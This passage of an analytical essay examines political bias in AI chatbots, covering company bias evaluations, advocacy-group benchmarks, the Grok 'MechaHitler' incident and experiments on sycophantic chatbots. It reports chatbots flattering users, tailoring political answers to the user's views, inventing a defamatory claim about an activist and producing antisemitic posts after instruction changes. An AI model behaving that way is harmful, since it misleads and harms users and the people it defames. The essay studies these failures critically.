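Readers can mistake an unwelcome fact for slant, as Hall acknowledges. That probably explains little here, because most of the questions were about values. The prompt is a bigger worry. Schaul says that Westwood and Hall's study used the same prompt as the Post, apart from a longer length limit, so the models in their study may also have responded as if they were writing essays. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models' default answers, which still tended to please the liberal side more. Together, the two studies are the best evidence that many models have a real lean, which people on both sides can see.

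### Paired requests and the companies' own scores

To test whether conservatives get worse help, Anthropic gives Claude paired requests, such as for two persuasive essays on health care, one for each party's policy. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated version with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Another model grades whether the two responses match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

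In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, two Claude models scored 94 and 95 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97, Grok 4 96, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. A few months earlier, readers had rated Grok the most left-leaning model. The two findings can both be true, because a model can help both parties' speechwriters equally and still lean left when someone asks for its own answer.

Claude had improved by September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, compared with 94.9 for Mythos 5. The model had become fairer with requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. It also refused 2.1 per cent of political requests, down from 5.1. These results suggest that Claude rarely gives conservatives worse help. But the score doesn't show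 which side got the worse reply in the remaining pairs, and each test covers only one reply to a short prompt, mostly about American politics.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five per topic, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A grading model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than its earlier models. It also reported that angry liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did, a result that conservatives could cite.

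OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, up to 1 per cent of political responses could be biased. OpenAI left out answers that rely on web search, so its test doesn't cover the Media Research Center's complaint, made to Fox News, that chatbots rely on left-leaning news outlets.

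Hall objects to both companies' methods because they use their own models as judges. A model may not detect a slant it shares, and in Hall's research, models' ratings often differed from those of ordinary Americans. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5, which agreed with the Claude grader on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human graders agreed only 85 per cent of the time in a similar test. But the two models could still share a bias. Because Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, a conservative organisation could rerun the test with its own judges.

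### Evidence that favours one side

Many models lean somewhat left, though the best ones help both sides about equally. Whether the lean is unfair to conservatives depends partly on where it comes from.

On some questions, such as whether human activity is warming the planet, the evidence favours a position that Americans associate with one party. These associations can change while the evidence stays the same. Republicans often cited the economic case against tariffs before Trump, but a model that repeats it now may seem left-leaning.

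Conservatives have no grounds to complain about an accurate answer if the model presents evidence against left-wing positions just as plainly. If it cites economists against tariffs, it should cite them just as readily against rent control. The Decoder argues more broadly about the Post's test that the right-leaning answer on some topics conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights. The point about science is sound, but the one about rights is weaker because people disagree about which rights exist and how far they extend, and evidence cannot settle that.

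Evidence cannot explain the whole lean either. Hall told the Post that most political questions require you to take the facts and "add your values on top of them". Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Research can show whether executions deter murder, but whether a murderer deserves to die is a question of values.

### Choices made in training

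Training may give a model a political lean that nobody intended. Barmettler cites research in which models started near the centre and moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions, but Ceron and colleagues found most of the political pattern already in place before that stage. Both findings could be right for the models studied, and later training may strengthen a lean that models have already picked up from their initial training text.

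The critic who repeated the Post's test offers a broader version of Semafor's explanation for the missing Trump poem. Developers work especially hard to stop models from producing bigotry, because an incident like Grok's praise of Hitler does a company lasting damage. The bigotry that models most easily recognise online often appears alongside praise for Trump, so they may learn to avoid ordinary conservative views too, though this is a guess. The critic also points out that companies sell the same model in Houston and London. Many British conservatives support public health care, so an answer that sounds moderate to them may sound left-wing in Texas.

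An accidental lean can still be unfair, just as Peters's hiring program could discriminate without anyone meaning it to. Suppose a model refuses to write a speech for lower immigration because the request resembles hateful text, but writes one for higher immigration. The person who wanted the first speech gets worse service for no good reason. A slight lean in answers that everyone receives is a lesser wrong because it gives no individual worse service, but the company still breaks a promise if it has said that its chatbot is objective.

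Developers become more responsible for a political lean once they know about it and can reduce it, and a company that advertises balance but leaves a known lean in place can no longer call it accidental. Westwood, Hall and Grimmer found that readers saw less slant when models were told to take a neutral stance. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on traits such as not being identifiable as liberal or conservative from its answers.

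### The developers' own politics

Vance's explanation was that developers build their own views into their models. Employees of the leading American AI companies are on average younger, better educated and more liberal than the population as a whole, and many live around San Francisco. They might easily mistake a liberal phrase for a neutral one and approve it.

American developers' politics probably explains less of chatbots' political lean than Vance supposes. The Post found a strong lean in a Chinese model, and a weaker one in Grok and Arya, whose owners wanted the opposite. Barmettler found no connection between a model's country of origin and its position on the Swiss questionnaire. American developers could still have influenced other models indirectly, since The Decoder suggests that Grok may have learned from other chatbots' outputs. The evidence on whether companies add to the lean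 is mixed. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models that developers keep private were more culturally progressive than those anyone can download, but Barmettler found no such difference.

A company would wrong conservatives by holding them to a standard its staff would not accept for their own side, but not merely by employing liberals. For example, staff might excuse a refusal to help with a post about Vance as sensible caution but fix the same refusal about Newsom as a fault. Doing this knowingly while promising neutrality would be worse. None of these tests can detect such a double standard, because they examine a model's answers and not the decisions behind them. Outsiders would need to see which complaints a company received, which ones it acted on and how long it took.

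## Whether the same standing could be given to every movement that asks

Suppose a company discovered such a double standard and decided to make amends by deferring to conservatives on the questions they care about. Other groups would soon ask for the same treatment. If the company defers because a belief is part of people's identity, or because outsiders have long misjudged those who hold it, Christians, Palestinians and vegans can give the same reason. The company should consider what would happen if it deferred to every group that could give that reason before it defers to any of them.

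Many groups outside the American right already want different answers from AI. Progressive scholars, Christian organisations, Jewish groups and animal advocates have published demands, and most have tested models to support their case.

### AI on the side of the oppressed

Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026), in *Information Access of the Oppressed*, reject neutrality as a goal, whereas most people who complain about slant think a chatbot should be neutral and has failed. They see search engines and chatbots as sites of conflict between oppression and emancipation, and they openly side with the oppressed. In their view, a platform that gives equal space to oppressive and emancipatory politics falsely equates the two.

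Mitra and colleagues take their argument from Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who criticised schools in which teachers deposit knowledge in passive students. They see the same relationship between the technologists who build a chatbot and the users who cannot change it. Freire also thought that nobody could give people liberation as a gift. Mitra and colleagues therefore propose platforms that designers leave partly unfinished for marginalised communities to rebuild and govern, rather than asking OpenAI for more progressive answers. These platforms would have no central point that a government or company could seize.

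Mitra and colleagues draw their evidence from cases in which owners and governments pushed their politics into AI, not from tests of models. The cases include Trump's order, China's rules on "core socialist values" and Grok's promotion of a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa. They are good reasons to worry about a few people controlling the technology, and many conservatives would agree, but they are less help in deciding who the oppressed are.

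Mitra and colleagues list religious persecution and transphobia among the forms of oppression they want to end. Kristie Higgs, the Christian whose school dismissed her over Facebook posts, could claim religious persecution, while her critics would accuse her of transphobia. Mitra and colleagues expect such disputes. They warn that reactionaries borrow the language of social justice to claim "false victimhood", and they want critical scholarship to help communities tell false claims from real ones. But that gives critical scholars a large say in whose suffering counts, which is hard to reconcile with Freire's insistence on trusting the people. A community of conservative Christians could also ask to rebuild part of the platform, and the paper gives no procedure for answering them that they would likely accept.

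GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, made a simpler demand in 2025. After Meta said it was correcting its models' left lean, GLAAD complained that the new Llama 4 model was bringing up conversion therapy, the practice of trying to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity. It objected to treating junk science as one side of a debate. The major American medical associations reject conversion therapy as ineffective and harmful, so Meta could accept GLAAD's objection on the evidence, without deferring to the group.

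### A Christian standard for everyday advice

Gloo, a company in Boulder, Colorado, builds data and AI tools for churches and other faith-based organisations. According to Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026), the company wants to influence how developers train AI for religious settings. Its researchers have made the most detailed case that chatbots fail Christians.

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) put 807 questions about matters such as money, health, friendship and faith to 20 models. Other language models, playing the part of experts, scored the answers against a broad account of a good life that people of many outlooks could share, and against a Christian one. The average score was 78 out of 100 on the broad standard and 61 on the Christian one, and every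 model did worse on the Christian standard. For questions about faith the average fell from 79 to 48, but for health it fell only from 80 to 75.

Skytland and colleagues call the models' usual outlook "Procedural Secularism". Models avoid commitments about God, put personal autonomy and well-being first, and talk about morality in the language of therapy or general consensus. The researchers worry that this amounts to "digital catechesis", religious instruction by repetition, in which users slowly absorb a secular idea of what matters. They acknowledge that they measured the models' answers but not how those answers affected readers.

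In one of their examples, a user who has been badly hurt by a close friend asks for help with forgiving them. The usual answer recommends journaling, therapy and time, and says that letting go of resentment benefits the person who forgives. That answer scores low on the Christian standard, while one that cites Ephesians and suggests prayer and perhaps a pastor scores high. But the user never mentioned religion, and could have been a Muslim or an atheist.

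Skytland and colleagues say they do not want a Christian answer to every question, and that their scores measure fit with one worldview, not correctness. But they criticise answers that agree with Christian values and lack theological grounding. They also found that models can write explicitly Christian answers when a user asks for one. Their complaint is therefore about how models answer by default, which affects every user.

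A judge told to look for Christian reasoning will mark down answers without it, and a judge looking for Buddhist or Marxist reasoning would probably do the same, so the 17-point drop is not evidence of hostility to Christians. The results do support Charles Taylor's point that a secular default is one outlook among several, but a Christian default would also be only one of them.

The scores are also unstable. GPT-5.2 scored 66 on the Christian standard in the December tests behind the earlier paper and 78 in the June tests, which covered 36 models and are reported in Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026). The report nevertheless describes GPT-5.2 as a new addition. Gloo says the smaller average gap in June may only reflect which models it tested, and the models it uses as judges may have changed without its knowledge. For one OpenAI model, the share of answers to other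 questions that the faith judge considered relevant rose from 24 to 39 per cent between the two rounds, although Gloo had not changed its settings.

Gloo also has a commercial interest in its complaint. It says its own models, which it trained on Christian material, beat the others by more than 30 points on faith. Those models are a respectable answer to the complaint, since Christians who want a Christian adviser can use one, much as conservatives can use Gab's Arya.

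### Antisemitism and the argument about Israel

The Anti-Defamation League, founded in 1913 to fight the defamation of Jews, has published two tests of AI models. In both, protecting a people is hard to separate from defending a political position.

For ADL's *Generating Hate*, published in March 2025, researchers asked four models how far they agreed with 86 statements, collecting 34,400 responses. The most troubling result concerned the attacks of 11 September 2001. All four models firmly rejected the claim that the US government was behind the attacks, but when the statement blamed "the Jews" instead, only GPT firmly rejected it. Anyone can object to that result, because the other three models treated two equally false conspiracy theories differently.

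Other statements concerned Israel and the war in Gaza, and here the method drew more criticism. In Jewish Insider's *Leading AI tools demonstrate ‘concerning’ bias against Israel and Jews* (2025), Meta said that the ADL had tested an old model, and that people usually ask open-ended questions instead of making a model choose from a list. Google said the ADL had tested a version of Gemini meant for developers. Each prompt also asked, oddly, for "the most likely answer", which a model could take as a request to guess what most people would say. The four options had no midpoint. Models refused questions about Israel more often than any others, and the ADL left refusals out of its averages. It granted that refusing to answer might be sensible when a statement was prejudiced, but suggested that it could also be a form of bias.

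The ADL itself warned that using one scale for every statement risked mixing factual errors with prejudice. This limitation is serious when the subject is a war, because a model that condemns an Israeli military operation is making a judgment that many Israelis share, rather than an error that historians can demonstrate, such as Holocaust denial.

The ADL's second test was better designed. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats with the models, including open-ended questions, long conversations, documents and images. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100. But the ADL made "anti-Zionist" content a subcategory of antisemitism, defining it as antisemitism that targets Zionists or Zionism, the movement for a Jewish state. The meaning of the scores therefore depends heavily on which statements the ADL put in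 that subcategory.

Digitpatrox's *Grok is the most antisemitic chatbot according to the ADL*, a repost of an article from The Verge, gives two examples. One is "Zionists helped plan 9/11", an old slander with "Jews" changed to "Zionists". The other is that the United Nations had no right to create a state out of Palestine and that Israel is therefore illegal. Some people say this because they hate Jews, but others say it as a claim about history and law. Outside the multiple-choice questions, the ADL gave its highest scores to models that told the user the prompt was harmful and explained why. In one type of prompt, the user asked for equally persuasive evidence for and against a statement. A model that provided this for the statement about Israel's founding would presumably have lost marks.

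Jews themselves disagree about where to draw this line. Mondoweiss (2025), a publication hostile to the ADL, quotes the group's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, saying in 2021 that "anti-Zionism is antisemitism". It adds that the ADL's website used to say that anti-Zionism was not always antisemitic. According to Digitpatrox, the group's critics include other Jewish organisations and some of its own staff. The ADL can rightly reply that many Jews feel a deep attachment to Israel, and that people who attack "Zionists" often mean Jews. These points justify testing for the slander about 9/11. But a developer that wanted to defer to Jews would have to choose which ones, and so take a side in their disagreement.

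The ADL wants developers to work with it and other expert groups on bias tests. It also wants governments to require independent audits, as well as disclaimers on answers about controversial topics, "particularly the Israel-Palestine conflict". One expert group it names, Builders for Tomorrow, helped produce the 2025 report and describes its mission as combating "anti-Jewish and anti-West ideologies". People of any party can support protecting Jews from hatred, but opposing "anti-West" ideologies is a political programme.

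### The interests of animals

Animal advocates speak for creatures that will never use a chatbot. In 2022 the philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Yip Fai Tse argued that AI ethicists had wrongly considered only humans. AI already affects animals directly, for instance on factory farms, and language models can repeat the prejudice that animals' suffering hardly matters.

A group of researchers and advocates later built AnimalHarmBench, described in *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (2025). They took 1,850 questions from the titles of Reddit posts and generated 2,500 more by combining 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Other language models judged whether each answer was likely to increase or reduce harm to animals. Scores varied significantly between models and between kinds of animal. As with Gloo's benchmark, the result depends on what the judges look for. Anyone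 designing such a test has to decide whether an ordinary recipe for roast chicken counts as harm, and most cooks would answer differently from most vegans.

Scientists can investigate the advocates' basic claim that animals can suffer. In 2024 a large group of researchers declared that there was strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds. How much a pig's suffering should weigh against a farmer's livelihood is a question of values, and reasonable people differ widely on it.

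An AI that deferred to each group's beliefs would not help animal advocates, just as it would not help environmentalists who want to close coal plants. Farmers would still hear what they already believe, and their animals would be no better off. The advocates need to persuade the farmers. They have had some success with developers by arguing on the merits. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, includes the welfare of non-human beings among the things Claude should weigh. Anthropic could adopt that principle because it found the argument convincing, whatever it thought of vegans.

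### What the demands would cost

| Demand | Basis of the claim | What would change | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emancipatory platforms | Oppressed people should control the tools that shape what they know | Marginalised communities would build and govern the system | Technology companies, and anyone the communities regard as an oppressor |
| A Christian standard | Secular defaults gradually teach users a secular outlook | Everyday advice would more often draw on Scripture and prayer | Users of other faiths or none |
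| Tests for antisemitism | Falsehoods and hatred endanger Jews | Models would rebut slanders, and would also call some claims about Israel harmful | Bigots, but also people who criticise Israel without hating Jews |
| Weight for animals | Animals can suffer | Models would mention harm to animals and suggest ways to avoid it | Farmers, and users who did not want moral advice with a recipe |

Other people would bear part of the burden of meeting each of these demands. That alone is not enough to reject a demand, since a bigot has no right to help with spreading a lie about Jews, and a farmer may have to hear unwelcome facts about pigs. But somebody has to weigh the benefit against the burden, and a developer that defers to the claimant has agreed not to.

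Even demands that don't contradict each other can be hard to meet together. Suppose a user asks how long to roast a leg of lamb for Easter. Someone applying Gloo's standard might like the answer to mention the Resurrection, and an animal advocate might want a sentence about how lambs die. Each addition would be short, but if every movement with a view on food, religion or farming got one, the user would have to read several paragraphs to find the roasting time.

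### One question, two demands

The problem is harder when two groups want opposite answers. The ADL finds bias against Israel, but King, Abbas and Jegić (2026), in *The political economy of AI*, analysed ChatGPT's writing in English and Arabic and concluded that it was biased against Palestinians in both. ChatGPT left out historical and legal context, the status of Palestinians as refugees and their right of return, and it repeated Israeli narratives that deny the Nakba. The word means "catastrophe", and Palestinians use it for their mass displacement in 1948.

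Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether the founding of Israel was legitimate. Some campaigners for Israel want it to answer that it was, and that anyone who denies this is antisemitic. Some campaigners for the Palestinians want it to say that the state was founded on dispossession and had no right to exist on those terms. Neither the ADL nor King and colleagues put their position so bluntly. Each side can point to a people with a long history, a painful memory and good reason to fear what outsiders say about them, so both deserve deference if those things earn it.

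The chatbot could try to satisfy both sides by deferring to each user's own community. The ADL's 2025 study gave some of its imaginary users names, including Tova, Fatima and Emily. A deferential chatbot would tell Tova that Israel's founding was legitimate and Fatima that it was not, but it would be guessing their politics from their names and might be wrong about both. It would also need an answer for Emily, who belongs to neither community, and the two sides would again argue over what that answer should be.

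A developer could instead defer to whichever group is more vulnerable, as Mitra and colleagues' commitment to the oppressed might suggest. But Jews are a small people who survived a genocide, and millions of Palestinians are refugees or live under occupation. To rank them, the developer would have to decide which history matters more, which is much of what the two sides are arguing about. Counting supporters would be simpler but worse, because deference was supposed to protect small peoples.

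So the chatbot has to answer on other grounds. It can say that in 1947 the UN General Assembly recommended dividing Palestine into a Jewish state and an Arab state, that Jewish leaders accepted the plan and Arab leaders rejected it, and that Israel declared independence in May 1948. It can say that more than 700,000 Palestinians fled or were driven out during the war and that Israel did not let most of them return. These facts rebut both the claim that the UN created Israel on its own and denial of the Nakba. The chatbot can also explain the main arguments about legitimacy and who makes them. This answer includes the facts each side feared the chatbot would omit, without endorsing either side.

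Some of the complaints in this conflict are much easier to resolve. Outlook India reports that ChatGPT called freedom for Palestinians a "complex and highly debated issue" but treated freedom for Israelis as a right. OpenAI can make the model answer both questions the same way without taking a position on 1948.

A developer could also offer every group a say in how it makes decisions, without promising any of them a particular answer. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) calls this "procedural standing", meaning that people affected by a system can influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about it, not just supply data. Mushkani is especially concerned with categories, because people who can dispute a model's answers often cannot dispute the categories behind them. With the ADL's index, for example, a Palestinian group, or a Jewish group that opposes Zionism,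 could challenge the decision to class a statement about the United Nations as antisemitic, and the ADL could defend it.

A company can hear one group without refusing to hear another, so it can give this kind of standing to everyone. But Mushkani also includes a veto among the powers that affected people might have, and if a company gave one to both sides of the argument about 1948, between them they would block every possible answer. The proposal is also untested on political chatbots. It draws on 11 expert interviews and three projects about city streets and public spaces, where people disagreed, probably less bitterly than Israelis and Palestinians do, about what makes a street inclusive.

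### Whether religion has a stronger claim

Many countries give religion special protection in their constitutions. If religion deserves it, perhaps a developer should defer to Gloo's Christians even if it does not defer to conservatives or vegans. The French political theorist Cécile Laborde concluded in *Liberalism's Religion* (2017) that no single quality makes religion special. "Religion" covers several things, including rituals, duties, communities and theories of the universe. Each matters for its own reasons, and some non-religious things matter for the same reasons.

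When people ask for an exemption from a general rule, Laborde thinks the important value is integrity, by which she means living by what you believe you must do. Simcha Goldman, the Air Force officer who wanted to wear a yarmulke, had a claim of this kind, and so does a pacifist who refuses to fight, whether or not they believe in God. The commitment must be sincere and not morally abhorrent. Laborde then asks how heavily the rule burdens the person compared with the good it does, and whether the majority has arranged things so that its own members never face that burden.

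On this account, the mourner who keeps shiva, the trade unionist who will not cross a picket line and the vegan who wants a menu without meat have the same kind of claim. A chatbot that kept suggesting lamb to the vegan would fail in the same way as one that told the mourner to go back to work. Religious users will probably make more of these claims than political ones, because religions have more rules about what their own members eat, wear and do. But their claims would succeed because of what they ask for, so a similar request from a secular user should succeed too.

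Gloo's demand is weaker. A Christian who receives secular advice about forgiveness can say "I'm a Christian" and ask again, which is a very light burden. A defender of Gloo could draw on Laborde's point about majorities to object that secular users never have to state their beliefs. The objection is fair, and a setting that lets Christians state their faith once would largely meet it. Quoting Ephesians to an atheist would not meet it, because nobody's integrity depends on the advice a stranger receives.

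Laborde also argues that a state should sometimes keep its distance from religion. In her view, officials should justify laws with reasons that citizens in general can understand and assess, and the state should not endorse an identity in a way that marks other people as lesser citizens or impose a complete way of life. OpenAI is not a state and has no duty to follow these rules, but a company whose chatbot serves people of every faith has a similar reason to rely on arguments they can all assess. An atheist can consider whether resentment harms the person who feels it, but cannot assess an instruction supported only by the authority of Scripture.

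By that test, the animal advocates have a better claim to influence a chatbot's default answers than Gloo does, although their movement is secular and has no constitutional protection. Anyone can examine the evidence that pigs feel pain. But Laborde's argument does not favour secular movements in general. A party's slogan about national destiny may be as hard for outsiders to assess as a doctrine about the Trinity, and official endorsement of it can make opponents feel just as excluded.

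Religious bodies do have more authority than political movements to say what their teachings require. Laborde thinks associations have an interest in interpreting their own doctrines, because a judge who has never belonged to a church is badly placed to say what its creed requires. If a chatbot tells a Catholic the wrong days for fasting in Lent, the Catholic Church can correct it with an authority that no organisation has over conservatism or environmentalism. But this authority is over what Catholics are supposed to do, and a chatbot can report the Church's rules to anyone, Catholic or not, without telling them to fast.

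## Whether movements want even-handed answers or agreement

No organisation speaks for all conservatives, so nobody can look up what they want from a chatbot. Their complaints are a poor guide, because nearly everyone who objects to slant asks for fairness or truth, and people who wanted agreement would probably use the same words. Their behaviour when they control a chatbot or can choose between several is more informative.

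### Grok under an owner who shared the complaint

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots that Musk considered left-leaning. When an early audit found that Grok leaned left too, the company promised to make it more neutral.

Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) describes two changes to Grok's instructions that embarrassed xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's instructions included an order to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee, said Musk had not been involved, and reversed the change. In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about baseball or taxes. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised modification and promised to publish Grok's system prompt from then on.

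Musk openly sought the next changes. In June Grok answered that violence by right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier, which several studies support. After an X user complained that this answer was too progressive, Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. He also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. According to Czopek, the replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

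Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then described electing more Democrats as "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 8 July, Grok wrote that people with Jewish surnames repeatedly appeared in "extreme leftist activism", recommended Hitler to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening.

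Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A fuller xAI statement, quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to other people's posts on X, including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* calls this a flimsy excuse and points to Musk's wish for a politically incorrect model. Either way, the posts are weak evidence of what Musk or other conservatives wanted, since xAI deleted them and apologised.

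Grok's ordinary answers are better evidence. The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, to Grok under each of the system prompts xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the results. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

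xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, and on the same questions it was much more neutral. The company therefore already had a fairly even-handed chatbot when it gave the public a more conservative one. Grok 4, released that July, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions about abortion or immigration, which xAI said it would correct.

The fixes Musk publicly promised that summer would move the model's answers to the right. He could reply, and may believe, that the media are biased, so a model that stops relying on them will move to the right as it becomes more accurate. But someone who wanted accuracy would also correct answers that were too kind to conservatives. xAI withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness after the Hitler posts but restored a version of it within a week.

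Even Musk, Grok's owner, could not make its answers reliably match his politics. In the Washington Post's test a year later, Grok still gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. On trans rights, however, it gave only the right-leaning position, which matched Musk's public stance, and The Decoder suspects that somebody intervened on that topic.

Outsiders can detect that a company has changed how its model answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked a model the same questions at two different times and tested whether the answers differed by more than chance. In a trial with Grok 4's real system prompt, the method caught all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons where nothing had changed. The method does not show whether a change made the model fairer.

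### The Missouri letters and the Starbuck settlement

Andrew Bailey, Missouri's attorney general, had legal powers that most people who complain about chatbots lack. In July 2025 he sent letters about a test in which chatbots had ranked Trump last on antisemitism. He objected that Trump had moved the American embassy to Jerusalem, had brokered agreements between Israel and Arab states, and had Jewish family members. He presented the matter as consumer protection, arguing that companies that advertise accurate answers should not mislead Missourians, and he wanted internal records to find out whether they had.

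The facts Bailey listed belong in any good answer to the question. But an even-handed chatbot would set out each president's record and leave the ranking to the user. Microsoft's Copilot had reportedly declined to rank anyone, and Microsoft received a letter anyway. Bailey may have wanted a higher ranking for Trump rather than a neutral answer, or his office may just have read the test carelessly.

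Robby Starbuck, an activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, had a much stronger grievance, because Meta's chatbot had said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when he was at home in Tennessee. He sued Meta for defamation in April 2025. They settled in August, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. They said jointly that the aim was to reduce both bias and invented facts.

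A socialist whom Meta AI had falsely accused of rioting could have brought the same suit, so Starbuck's claim did not depend on deference to conservatives. The settlement is harder to classify. Correcting the false statement would have repaired the wrong, but Meta also gave Starbuck an advisory role, so one movement's campaigner has a say in answers that everybody receives. He might use the role only to find errors and double standards, which would help users of any politics. The arrangement would look more even-handed if Meta offered critics from other movements the same access.

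### What users choose and what they approve of

Musk, Bailey and Starbuck are unusually influential, and other conservatives may want something different. Experiments on ordinary users have had mixed results.

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Eder, Lechner and Jakesch had 1,000 people spend a few minutes discussing a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with a version of GPT-5 that argued for or against. Participants found the chatbot more competent, warm and trustworthy when it shared their opinion. Matching its personality to theirs had little or no such effect.

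*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports similar results on gun control, abortion, immigration and health care. Across three experiments, 3,285 people talked to chatbots instructed either to validate or to challenge their views. Participants consistently preferred the agreeable chatbots and judged them to be unbiased, while they judged the disagreeable ones to be highly biased.

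The second result makes complaints about bias difficult to interpret. Someone who perceives agreement as neutral can sincerely ask for a neutral chatbot and be satisfied only by one that agrees. But a chatbot instructed to challenge the user is not neutral either, so participants had some reason to call it biased. Their preference for a chatbot that agreed with them over one that argued therefore does not show that people would choose agreement over a fair account of both sides.

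Studies that include balanced answers are more encouraging. Stray and colleagues found that readers approved of balanced answers nearly as much as answers arguing their own side. In *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Andrew Hall, who consults for Meta, reports that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers best. Hall suspects that people are torn between preferring neutrality on reflection and enjoying agreement in the moment. If so, users would appear more fair-minded in surveys than in records of which chatbots they return to.

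*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) came closer to recording a real choice. The study used two fact-checking chatbots built from the same model, with no neutral option. One searched left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and MSNBC and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles. The other did the same for the right, using outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. When 293 Americans chose between them after seeing the lists of outlets, 88.8 per cent of liberals took the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2 per cent of conservatives took the right-leaning one. Three quarters of moderates also chose the left-leaning chatbot, which suggests that part of its appeal was the reputation of its sources.

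### What agreement costs in knowledge

Those who chose the right-leaning chatbot got slightly worse information. It correctly labelled 80 to 86 per cent of true headlines, compared with 88 to 91 per cent for the left-leaning one, and did as well or slightly worse on false headlines. Both had to consult fact-checking sites where possible, so a partisan chatbot without that rule would probably do worse. People believed the chatbots' errors. When a chatbot wrongly labelled a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as it rose when the chatbot labelled it correctly.

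In the other experiment by He and colleagues, 412 people used both chatbots. Correct verdicts changed their minds even when the chatbot leaned the opposite way and was not the one they would have picked. The chatbot's politics made a small difference only when it confirmed a true headline that was unwelcome to the user.

Agreement can also make people surer of what they already think. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The third experiment, described in Hedrih (2026), *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, compared chatbots that supplied facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts contributed most to extreme attitudes, and validation contributed most to enjoyment.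 A developer could therefore keep a friendly tone and add the missing facts without losing much of what users liked.

Other experiments complicate this picture. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people discussed choices with an ordinary chatbot that tended to side with them, yet on average they moved away from their initial leanings, perhaps because even a flattering answer can mention something the user had missed. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from partisan or neutral versions of GPT-4o. Those with partisan assistants did better, particularly when the assistant opposed their views, but they undervalued its help and overvalued the neutral version's. Bias may do less harm when users notice and resist it than when it seems like common sense to them.

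### Timoneda's test of six systems

Users who don't choose a congenial chatbot can still get congenial answers if an ordinary one adjusts to them. Timoneda (2026) measured this in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, using 7,500 conversations with six systems. A scripted user chatted about a topic for several turns, revealing an opinion but never naming a party, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The scripts differed only in the user's opinions, which Timoneda assigned at random, so any systematic difference in the answers came from those opinions.

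The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. Two language models scored each answer and agreed on its classification 94 per cent of the time. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own, even if it explained both sides at length. The table shows the results for abortion, on a scale from 0 (should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (should be legal in all cases).

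| System | Refusals | Average position when it took one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | From 4.82 for strong conservatives to 8.40 for strong liberals |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate, and mostly given to strong conservatives |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | From 0.07 for strong conservatives to 4.05 for strong liberals |
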